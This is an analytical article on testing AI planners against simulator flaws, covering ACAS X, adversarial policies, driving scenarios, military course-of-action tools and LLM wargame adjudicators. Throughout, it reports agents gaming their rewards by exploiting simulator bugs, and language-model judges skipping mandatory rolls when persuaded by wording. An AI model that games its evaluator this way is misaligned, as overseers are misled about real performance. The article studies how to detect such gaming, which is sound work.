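The team ran the search on 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. With three aircraft, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then made things worse, so these figures are not failure rates. A near collision might still have been possible in the encounters where the search found none.

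With the same computing time, random sampling found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters. This is unsurprising, because near collisions are rare with ACAS X. In a separate evaluation of about 6 million simulated encounters, their probability was about 1 in 5,700 per encounter.

Most failures had several causes, and many involved bad timing. In one encounter, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft dropped below the other one during the five-second delay, so the climb brought them closer together. In other encounters, a pilot first moved opposite to the advice, or turned hard while the other aircraft descended steeply.

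The three-aircraft search exposed a fault in ACAS X's logic. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to go up and the other down. In rare cases, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they came together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

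Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They ran two simulators in parallel with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when one system failed and the other did not. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions, 27,000 in all. ACAS X alone failed on 28 paths, and when the team reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed on 39. Paths with the same starting position are often similar, so the number of starting positions is a better measure. The difference was larger by that measure, with 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts partly because it warns later, but the search showed that this sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

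### Opponents that win by falling over

An adversary can also play the opponent. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that other researchers had trained for two-player games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained through self-play, against earlier versions of its opponent, for hundreds of millions of steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3 percent as many steps.

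The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The team then hid the blocker's position from the runner and repeated the games.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning because the sight of its body led the runner's network to choose bad movements, not because it was good at blocking.

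The runner's losses can't be explained by the unfamiliar position alone. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1 percent of games, so a tester who tried only such odd opponents would have approved the runner. The adversary was less effective in other games. In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won less often against two others than normal opponents did. It also did poorly with four-legged robots, whose bodies gave it fewer joints to pose.

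A plan's high win rate against its training opponents is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against any other opponent, even a clumsy one. The runner's weakness came from the choice of training opponents, none of which lay on the floor. It doesn't depend on an error in the simulator's physics, because a real robot can lie on the floor too.

Training the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training largely avoided this. In either case, Gleave and colleagues could train a new adversary that won at least as often as the first, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. *Keep on Going* (2025) also trains humanoid robots against a learned attacker. It notes that an attacker rewarded only for lowering the robot's score can stay weak, and it gives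 its own attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures.

### Hard scenes for driving planners

Developers of self-driving cars use adversaries to create dangerous traffic, which is rare in recorded data. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), an adversary drives one car in a simulator, the planner under test drives another, and the remaining cars follow a standard traffic model. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from a probable collision and works backward to the movements that lead to it.

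Developers also train planners on the generated scenes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generates scenes that target a particular planner's weaknesses. On NeuroNCAP, a simulated benchmark of dangerous situations, training on these scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0 to 12.2 percent and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 percent. Training on adversarial scenes that didn't target any planner reduced SparseDrive's rate only to 19.1 percent and left DiffusionDrive's slightly higher, at 38.8 percent. A scene that makes one planner fail may therefore be a poor test of another.

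*CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into dangerous scenes and shows the planner how to avoid the collision. SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. The other study's starting rate was 28.0 percent, so the two results aren't comparable. A second planner, UniAD, improved a lot when the test only compared its intended path with a recording, but only modestly when its driving affected what happened next. Training DiffusionDrive on untargeted scenes had a similar result. A tester should therefore let the planner act and the scene respond, because a fixed recording can make a planner look safer than it is.

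### When the failure belongs to the simulator

An adversary optimizes its reward as hard as any other planner, and it can exploit the same flaws. If a bug makes a sound plan fail, the adversary is likely to find the bug and report a failure that would never happen in the real world. It also can't find failures that the simulator can't represent. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, which surveys 235 studies, calls these two problems false alarms and false confidence.

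The ACAS X simulator made some failures look too likely and ruled out others that could really happen. In some of the near collisions, one aircraft suddenly accelerated toward another just before they passed. Real pilots rarely do this, partly because ACAS X warns them of nearby traffic well before it gives any advice, but the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. Lee and colleagues therefore considered such failures even rarer than their model predicted. The simulated sensors also had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed in the end, so the search could not have found a collision caused by a bad radar reading or by a pilot who ignored the advice.

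The simulator also moved the aircraft in one-second steps with the Euler method, the same kind of approximation that Sims's swimmers exploited. By a rough calculation, an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second and turning through 45 degrees in ten seconds ends up about 125 feet from where it should be. That is a quarter of the horizontal distance that defines a near collision, so the failures would be worth replaying with a shorter step.

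Limiting the adversary to likely behaviour removes many unrealistic failures, but it doesn't detect errors in the simulator. The term p(x | s) measures how likely the pilots' behaviour is, not whether the simulator calculates its consequences correctly. If a bug makes aircraft collide during an ordinary turn, that failure gets a higher reward than a real but unusual one. This approach also needs data about how people behave, and because it only ranks failures, the search still returns the most likely one it has found, however unlikely that is.

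Other filters apply to the scenario itself. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* counts how often the adversary's car leaves the road. *KG-ASG* (2026) uses knowledge of real collisions to guide the adversary. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) looks for failures that the planner could have avoided, since an unavoidable crash is not evidence of a flaw in the planner. But if a simulator models braking incorrectly, it will also give wrong results about which crashes are avoidable.

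*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators and counts a failure in one as valid only if it recurs in others. This filters out failures caused by a bug that only one simulator has, but it also discards a real failure if only one of the three is accurate enough to reproduce it.

Experts can supply knowledge that the simulator leaves out. Lee and colleagues sorted the near collisions by hand and judged which combinations of manoeuvres would be very rare in practice, and the ACAS X developers confirmed the coordination fault. Experts can judge these failures more easily than Heron's dogfights, because each failure comes with a specific sequence of events. They can ask whether a pilot would make those turns, or whether the aircraft could have reached its starting position, which Lee and colleagues doubted in one case.

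### Repeating simulated failures on a test track

The strongest evidence that a simulated failure is real is that it also happens in the world. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated failures recurred with a real car running Apollo, an open-source driving program. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The team ran 1,294 simulations with random values for when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2 percent of the simulations.

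They then repeated seven of these cases on a test track with a moving dummy. Two had been unsafe in simulation and five safe.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe (5 cases) | 15 | 1 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, so the fault was in the driving program and not just in the simulator. The three safe runs don't prove that the simulated failures were false, because the team had to start the dummy by hand and the timing varied.

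One case that had looked safe in simulation was unsafe in the real test, where the car passed within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The team discovered this near miss only because they also repeated cases that had looked safe. A tester who repeats only the reported failures can measure false alarms but not the failures that the simulator misses.

Such tests are slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs. The team left out a group of simulated failures in which the pedestrian started late, because the equipment could not easily reproduce them.

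*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar test of two generated scenarios, each repeated 15 times on a closed road. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle in 73.3 percent of runs, and it failed to avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 60 percent. The paper concludes that its scenarios identify physical risks and not just simulation artifacts. That is reasonable for these two, but testing two chosen scenarios can't show how many of the others would also cause failures on a real road.

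### Training the simulator against the policy

An adversary can also attack the simulator instead of the plan. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose this for learned simulators. Developers usually train these to predict the next state accurately on average, but a policy can exploit a single bad prediction by returning to it again and again. Dann and colleagues instead look for the simulator that minimizes

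max over policies π of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|

This is the largest reality gap that any policy could produce, in either direction. If it is small, no policy can gain much by exploiting the simulator.

Nobody can try every policy, so the paper replaces this search with an easier one. At each step of a real run, compare the simulator's prediction with what actually happens, and let the error w be the distance between the two. (Where outcomes are random, w is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones.) Then train an adversary whose reward at each step is w. If E(π) is the total error that policy π collects, with later errors counting for less, the theorem states that

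max over π of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ γ · L · max over π of E(π)

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. Under every policy considered, the expected future rewards of two states in the simulator, such as two positions of a robot, must differ by no more than L times the distance between them. An error of w at one step can then change the predicted reward by at most L · w, and adding up these changes over the whole run gives the bound.

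For example, suppose the simulator misplaces a robot by at most 1 centimetre per step under any policy, each centimetre is worth at most 2 points, and γ is 0.9. The discounted errors add up to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 centimetres, so any policy's simulated score is wrong by at most 0.9 × 2 × 10 = 18 points.

The assumption about L is demanding. The paper proves that it holds if rewards, policies and predictions all change smoothly enough, but contact is not smooth. A foot one millimetre above the ground and a foot touching it can move very differently afterwards. For a simulator that has learned this difference, L may have to be so large that the bound is useless.

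The bound also works in only one direction. A large total error doesn't imply a large reality gap, although Dann and colleagues call the two searches dual. Their example of a harmless error is a television showing static in the background. A simulator that predicts the static badly can still predict every policy's reward perfectly, but an adversary rewarded for prediction errors might spend its time watching the television.

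A second network, called a critic, learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones, and a data-collecting policy goes where the critic finds the largest errors. The team also rewards this policy for doing the task, since it might otherwise collect data on how a robot tumbles after it has fallen. The simulator then trains on the new data, and the cycle repeats.

Dann and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. For each task, they collected a million steps of data, built a simulator from the data, and trained a new policy only in that simulator. The new policies came close to the best possible score on all four tasks. When the data instead came from a policy trained only to maximize reward, policies trained in the resulting simulator failed on three of the four. The final simulators were trained with an ordinary prediction loss, so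 the improvement probably came mostly from better data.

These experiments used a MuJoCo simulation as the "real" environment, so they don't show that the method works on a physical machine. The method also needs real data from wherever the simulator may be wrong. A related guarantee in the paper, for simulators trained on collected data, fails if the data don't cover the states that a policy that exploits the simulator would visit. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes developers can choose what to try in the real environment. Developers can do that with a cheap robot, but not with two airliners on a collision course.

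## Military courses of action generated by AI

A military staff can't fight a battle several times to find out which plan works, so it depends on simulators even more than robot builders do. It also has little to check them against. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences, and that virtually all of them succeeded. A combat model fitted only to successful missions would probably predict badly how a mission fails. Similarly, Singh's recording of a walking robot contained no falls, and the simulators that learned from it predicted very few.

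The RAND team's prototype planner trained by reinforcement learning in AFSIM, a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator. In very simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles, the simulated aircraft learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of jammers and decoys. Whether these tactics would fool a real missile crew depends on how well AFSIM models the crew and its radar. The team could not say how much computing time a realistic battle with dozens of aircraft and dozens of missile sites would need. They recommended balancing a simulator's speed against its accuracy.

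In a follow-up study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) advised the Air Force to make its existing simulators work with AI software. This is cheaper than building new ones, but analysts have probably used the existing simulators mostly to compare a handful of sensible plans, so errors that only a very strange plan would reveal may remain.

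### A fast simulator and a slow one

DARPA's SCEPTER programme (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency) uses both kinds of simulator. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, a simplified model explores a huge number of courses of action, and a few of the best then go to trusted high-fidelity simulators and human reviewers. The simplified model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 agents. At the lower speed, simulating a one-hour battle takes about a third of a second, so the planner could try 240,000 such battles in a day.

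The speed comes from simplifying the simulation. DARPA lists several methods, such as letting units affect only others nearby or replacing nonlinear relationships with linear ones. Either could mislead a planner. If units affect only their neighbours, a plan might place tanker aircraft outside a missile's simulated neighbourhood but within its real range. If the effect of jamming is linear, ten jammers do ten times as much as one, even if three would be enough to blind the radar.

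Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* describes three contractors' approaches. Charles River Analytics combines machine learning with rules of thumb that reduce the number of options, much as a driver at a junction considers left, right and straight ahead instead of every possible angle. The company developed this approach on strategy games under a $4 million contract, then won $9.9 million for a second phase. Parallax Advanced Research has experts draw a flowchart of a conflict, in which each situation offers a few options and each option leads to a new situation. A retired Air Force master sergeant drafted one chart with almost a thousand events. Parallax's software gives each situation a positive or negative value and runs through the chart repeatedly to find the best path.

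Both methods rule out many absurd plans because a person helps define the options, but they don't guarantee that the consequences are right. If an expert draws an arrow from "jam the radar" to "aircraft arrive safely" and forgets that the enemy has a second radar, the planner will keep choosing that arrow.

BAE Systems, the third contractor, runs existing military simulators many times and trains a simpler model on the results. A planner could exploit errors in this learned simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did when it made fireballs disappear. BAE's Marco Pravia acknowledged that human experts have to judge which details the simpler model can drop. This may be difficult because a detail that barely affects ordinary plans can determine whether an unusual one works. For example, fuel hardly affects the results of simulated missions that all refuel on schedule, but if the model leaves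 it out, a planner can rely on aircraft that never need to land.

### What the second stage can catch

Write J_fast(p) for a plan's score in the simplified model, J_high(p) for its score in the high-fidelity simulator and J_real(p) for its result in the world. The plan's total reality gap then has two parts:

J_fast(p) − J_real(p) = [J_fast(p) − J_high(p)] + [J_high(p) − J_real(p)]

Running the plan in the high-fidelity simulator measures how much of its score depends on errors in the fast model alone, but not how much depends on errors the two share. A plan that scores 90 in the fast model and 85 in the high-fidelity one looks sound, but it might be worth 40 in a real battle if both use the same exaggerated missile range. BAE's model is especially likely to share such errors because it learned from the simulators that will later check its plans. Only the human reviewers could notice that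 the range is exaggerated, and like the pilots who watched Heron's dogfights, they can suspect such an error but can't confirm it from a recording.

A British system shows how much a fast model can leave out. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained a planner for the enemy side, Red, to show the commander of the other side, Blue, the most damaging responses to a plan. In one scenario, Red has to destroy Blue's armoured units before they capture two bridges. After 17,587 training battles, Red won 91 percent of the time against a stronger Blue force.

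Chance and colleagues evaluated the planner over 200 battles, so random variation alone could move the 91 percent figure by about 4 points either way. The simulator also omits fuel, maintenance, morale and fatigue, and these omissions could matter much more. Fatigue probably makes little difference in a battle that lasts an hour, but fuel could if the winning plan sends jets across the map at full speed. A tester could add a fuel limit and retrain the planner to see how much of the 91 percent remains.

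Chance and colleagues intend their simulator to be used alongside a richer one such as Command, the wargame that Northrop Grumman used for Gamebreaker. They also trained a planner in Command, but for a different battle, so neither result can be used to check the other. In the Command battle, Blue's two tank groups and its frigate followed a fixed script. A Red plan that beats this script may fail against a Blue commander who changes plans after the first losses.

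The scoring may also have had a flaw. Red's units earned 5 points for an attack and lost 1 point of the victory bonus for every step the battle lasted. In principle, a unit with ammunition left could gain by attacking again instead of finishing the battle. Zhang and colleagues had warned that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour in unexpected ways.

If the enemy's simulated plan exploits a simulator flaw, Blue would prepare for an attack that can't happen, perhaps with forces it needs to defend against a feasible one.

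### How a shortlist concentrates exploits

Sending only the best-scoring plans to the slow simulator saves time, but it also favors exploits. Suppose a planner tries 10,000 plans, 1 in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the fast model, and the exploits score higher than every sound plan. About 10 of the plans will be exploits. If the planner sends the top 10 to the slow simulator, all 10 are exploits 54 percent of the time. On average, nearly 9 of the 10 are exploits, whereas ten plans picked at random would almost never include one.

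Now suppose the high-fidelity simulator catches 9 exploits out of 10 and passes every sound plan. The table shows the average numbers.

| | Exploits | Sound plans |
|---|---|---|
| All plans tried | 10 | 9,990 |
| Top 10 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Top 10 after the second simulator | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Top 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Top 50 after the second simulator | 1 | 40 |

With a shortlist of 10, about 41 percent of the plans that reach the human reviewers are exploits, even though the second simulator is right about 90 percent of them. A shortlist of 50 lowers the share to about 2 percent, but it requires five times as many slow simulations and gives the reviewers 41 plans to read instead of two. If they start with the plans that score best in the second simulator, the surviving exploit may well rank first again, because it benefits from an error in both simulators.

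Assuming that exploits outscore every other plan is pessimistic but plausible, since Feldt's overflow produced a perfect score. An exploit that scored no better than a typical sound plan would rarely reach the shortlist. But a planner that builds on its successes would produce many more than 10 exploits after finding the first.

It would help to also run a few mid-ranked plans and one written by the staff in the second simulator, because a tester who sees only the top 10 can't tell whether the search exploited the fast model. If the top plans lose half their score there and the others keep theirs, it probably did. If all of them lose about the same, the fast model just scores plans too high.

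DARPA recognises that people can review only a few plans and wants automatic measures of quality to help them. Such a measure is useful only as long as the planner doesn't train on it.

### From SCEPTER to DISCORD

SCEPTER should have finished by now. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* describes it as a three-year programme with a planned budget of $39 million, and BAE won its first contract in September 2022. DARPA's page describes the programme's aims and methods but gives no results. There seems to be no public count of how many shortlisted plans failed in the trusted simulators, which would be the most useful number for judging the method. Aaron Kofford, a DARPA programme manager, told Breaking Defense that military planners would judge whether the outputs were useful. That review tests whether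 a plan interests professionals, and a plan that exploits a simulator flaw might interest them a great deal.

DARPA's newer DISCORD programme (Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses) calls for a portfolio of "genuinely diverse strategies" that commanders can switch between as conditions change, rather than a single best plan. DARPA (2026) published the call for proposals on 15 May, with a deadline of 9 July. The work will take 24 months, so final results are unlikely before the second half of 2028.

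Allowing only one plan of each kind on a shortlist of ten limits the effect of any one simulator flaw. Plans that exploit a bug in the missile model, for example, would take up one place instead of all ten. But EA's testers used a similar rule to find more ways past their game's goalkeeper, so a varied shortlist could also contain ten different exploits.

DISCORD will also combine simulation with live sensor data, according to DARPA's summary of the call. If a real radar has a longer range than the simulated one, the program could correct the simulated range before anyone uses the plan. However, sensors record only situations that have occurred, so a plan built around an unprecedented move depends on parts of the simulator that no live data have tested.

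### The DASH experiments

The best public figures on how often machine-generated plans pass review come from the US Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each sprint, software teams build planning tools, and the Air Force compares the results with the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. A related 2026 experiment, MASH, linked several tools.

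| Round | Task | Speed | Plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decisions in a combat scenario | About 7 times faster with tools | No more mistakes with tools than without |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Tools: 10 plans in 8 seconds. People: 3 in 16 minutes | Tools about equal to people. One tool: 70% |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | Tools: under 1 minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97%. People: 48% |
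| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tools: identify, match, plan | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of 1, by one officer's account | Not published |

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* covers the first round. Executive Gov reported that crews ran a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because the run with the software came second, practice may account for some of the improvement.

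Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that in the second round, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check one company's output. Henley also reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent, so most of its errors probably had a common cause.

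In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, described the errors as subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor would not work properly. In a simulator, this flaw would be called a missing constraint. A specialist can spot it by reading the plan, without a second simulator, but only if they have the weather forecast and time to think about the sensor.

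Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third round the best tool's plans were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress, giving them unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also had to read and understand about 20 pages of new material, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The company that made the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all of this material beforehand.

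These conditions help explain why the machines only matched people in the second round but beat them easily in the third. The tasks were also different, and many of the companies had taken part before. The 97 percent is the best score among several tools, while the 48 percent describes people in general. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 90 percent of the time and evaluators checked 30 plans from each, the best would score about 97 percent by luck alone. That much luck can't explain a 49-point lead, but a buyer should expect the winning tool to do somewhat worse next time.

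A 48 percent success rate is also less alarming when a staff writes several plans. If each of three plans has an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is, though the commander still has to recognise which.

Neither Henley's article nor Ohlund's interview explains who judged the plans or by what criteria. A viable plan uses available forces, has enough fuel and respects the timing, but it can still lose. The evaluation probably couldn't have caught a wrong number in the briefing material. The experiment used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, so a plan could apply them correctly and still rely on a missile that performs much worse in reality. The simulation also couldn't handle weather properly, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

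The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about plans from a search like SCEPTER's. It was measured across all the plans evaluated, while a search passes on only its top scorers. At the same rate, 6,000 plans would include 180 bad ones, and if those scored highest, they could fill a shortlist of 10.

Ohlund pointed out that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13 steps with 97 percent accuracy on each, and the errors were independent, only 67 percent of plans would be error-free. MASH tested a shorter chain, with tools from different companies. One tool identified objects, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way. Such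 a chain can also hide errors, because the third tool builds on the first tool's identifications even when they are wrong. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further round that put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew and measured the operators' workload.

### When a language model decides who wins

In the simulators discussed so far, code or a trained network calculates who wins. In many wargames, a human umpire makes that decision, called adjudication, and a language model can now take the umpire's place. This gives the planner something new to exploit, because the model reads a description of the plan, and a more persuasive description can produce a better result from the same actions.

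The tabletop role-playing game *Call of Cthulhu* offers a simple way to measure this because its rules require a dice roll for certain risky actions. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) gave 22 language models situations in which a roll was mandatory, with the player's action phrased in various persuasive styles. On average, the models decided the outcome without a roll about 9 percent of the time. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 skipped the roll 18.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for the older GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

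A search can greatly increase the effect of a 9 percent error rate. Suppose a raid should succeed 30 percent of the time, but the model counts it as a success whenever it skips the roll. With a random wording, the raid's success rate rises only to about 36 percent. But a planner can try 50 wordings. If each has an independent 9 percent chance of triggering the error, at least one will do so more than 99 percent of the time. If that wording also triggers the error every time it is used, the planner can present a raid that never fails in the simulation.

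A tester can check for this by reducing the plan to a bare list of units, movements and times, and having the model judge it again. If the raid now fails as often as it should, its earlier success came from how the plan was written. The game's software could also roll the dice, leaving the model only to describe what happened. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes borrowing the established practices of wargame umpires to improve AI judges more generally.

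These remedies work best where the rules give a right answer. Political wargames often depend on questions that can't be answered from a table of probabilities, such as whether an ally will join a war. A tester can still check whether the wording changes the model's answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

Language models also play the commanders in some games, and experts disagree about their value. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls it a category error to treat games played entirely by language models as wargaming. It argues that wargames exist to study how people think under strategic conditions rather than to find the best strategy. On this view, a game between models can teach researchers about the models but very little about a nuclear crisis that humans control.

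Another essay in War on the Rocks suggests that the design of the game matters more than the model's character. It cites a study by Payne in which tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of simulations. In the essay's own runs, however, the models looked for ways to avoid escalation until the game's objectives changed. The evidence is thin, with only three cases and a few runs of each. But if the result holds up, a planner's nuclear strike may reflect what the game rewards, and rerunning the game with a different objective is an easy way to check.

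In November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis division, said the service plans to use AI planning tools for both its own side and the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). A capable simulated enemy would expose many plans that work only against a scripted opponent, but it would not expose an error in the simulator that both sides' planners rely on, such as a missile that always hits.

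Niewood also acknowledged that the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of real combat, is "not something we really know how to incorporate". Niewood thinks AI personas of commanders and operators might help. A persona that misreads a report or hesitates would be a more realistic opponent than one that sees everything, provided it makes the mistakes a real commander would. As Losey notes, China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe, so the Air Force has no recent wartime record to check a simulated Chinese commander against.

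## What each detection method catches and misses

A staff with a shortlist of plans and only a few days can use this table to choose which tests to run. It shows what the four methods and real trials catch and miss for each of the five kinds of flaw, and the last row lists false alarms. Entries marked "expected" follow from how the flaw works but seem not to have been tested.

| Flaw | Changed physics | Second simulator | Expert review | Scenario search | Real trial |
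|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Catches it if the tester changes the right setting. Slowing the engine's push stopped the flying cans, but a heavier can didn't | Catches it. MuJoCo threw out few cans, PhysX most of them | Catches visible effects. Engineers found 37 of 40 can clips implausible | Misses it, because the search uses the same faulty simulator (expected) | Catches it. The top policy in the faulty engine came fourth on a robot |
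| Wrong parameter | Catches it if the test range includes the true value (expected) | Misses it if both simulators use the same wrong number (expected) | Misses it. Too little friction looks like a slippery floor (expected) | Catches it if the search can vary the number (expected) | Catches it. Policies trained in one simulator failed on the real ball balancer |
| Missing constraint | Misses it if only numbers change. Every randomized arena allowed box surfing | Catches it if the second simulator has the constraint. Robots that never fell in a learned simulator fell in MuJoCo | Catches it if the expert knows the constraint. Physicists rejected carbon atoms that shared one point | Misses it. No scenario adds the absent rule (expected) | Catches it. A real robot stops at a wall |
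| Unrealistic information | Catches it if the tester changes the information. Shuffling food and poison ended the trick | Misses it if both simulators give the same exact data (expected) | Raises the suspicion. Pilots pointed out the dogfighting agent's perfect data | Misses it unless the search can corrupt the data. The ACAS X search could not | Catches it only with real sensors. Early X-62A flights used simulated opponents |
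| Wrong model of the opponent | Misses it, because the opponent stays the same (expected) | Misses it if both opponents follow the same script (expected) | Can catch it if the expert plays the opponent (expected) | Catches it. An adversary lying on the ground beat a trained runner | Rarely possible against a real enemy |
| None (sound plan) | False alarms. In the repaired engine, 27 of 197 ordinary successes failed on replay | Few in one check. A trusted walking policy fell once in 80 episodes | False alarms. Commentators took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake | Many false alarms. About half the failures from one driving simulator did not recur in others | False alarms if the measurements are poor |

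### Why a method can catch one exploit and pass another

If a simulator is missing a rule, changing friction or mass doesn't add it, so an exploit that relies on its absence keeps working. The exploit can even look more robust than a legitimate plan. Suppose halving friction slows a robot that walks normally by a third, but doesn't slow a robot that slips through a wall. A tester who prefers plans with stable scores will choose the one that goes through the wall.

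Numerical errors are also harder to expose than the case of Sims's swimmers suggests, where a shorter time step would have been enough. When Zhou and colleagues raised the number of iterations PhysX uses to solve for contact forces from 10 to 32, the engine still threw the can from 90 percent of positions, and the can's typical speed rose from 8.8 to 16.8 metres per second. The problem was that the engine removed the whole overlap in one step, and the extra iterations probably just made it better at doing so. Limiting the speed of separation to 0.1 metres per second stopped the throwing completely.

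Checking a plan in a second simulator won't catch an exploit that rests on an assumption both simulators share, such as an exaggerated missile range. The result can also depend on the second simulator's settings. In MuJoCo, the can was rarely thrown with the default contact setting, but it was thrown from 42 percent of positions when Zhou and colleagues made the contact stiffer.

The tester also has to choose what to measure in the second simulator. Singh first scored walking policies in MuJoCo using the reward they were trained on. Policies from two badly damaged learned simulators stood still and never fell, so those simulators ranked third and fourth out of nine. Singh then added a score that gives almost no credit for standing still.

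Real trials can mislead too. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the Habitat study, measured the error in a robot's estimate of its position. The error averaged about 7 centimetres with a laser scanner, but about 40 with wheel and motion sensors. Because success meant stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal, the team would have misjudged many runs without the scanner.

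### How people noticed the exploits

In most of the cases, people noticed the exploit in one of three ways. They saw odd behavior in a recording, as with the box surfers. They saw an implausibly good score, as with Feldt's perfect landings and the Habitat paths that were shorter than the shortest route. Or they saw the plan fail outside the simulator, as with the agent that had learned to make fireballs disappear.

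These cases are a biased sample because people can only report the exploits they notice. In a field without real trials, an exploit that gets a good but believable score and looks ordinary in a recording would probably never be reported. The table therefore makes every method look better than it is.

The cases differ most in whether anyone could check a strategy against reality, and how much effort that took. In Go or an Atari game, the program's rules are the real rules, so playing another game is enough to check a strategy. A run of the Habitat robot took about six minutes. Each test-track run with a dummy pedestrian took one person about a third of a working day. No such test is available for Heron's head-on attack or most battle plans.

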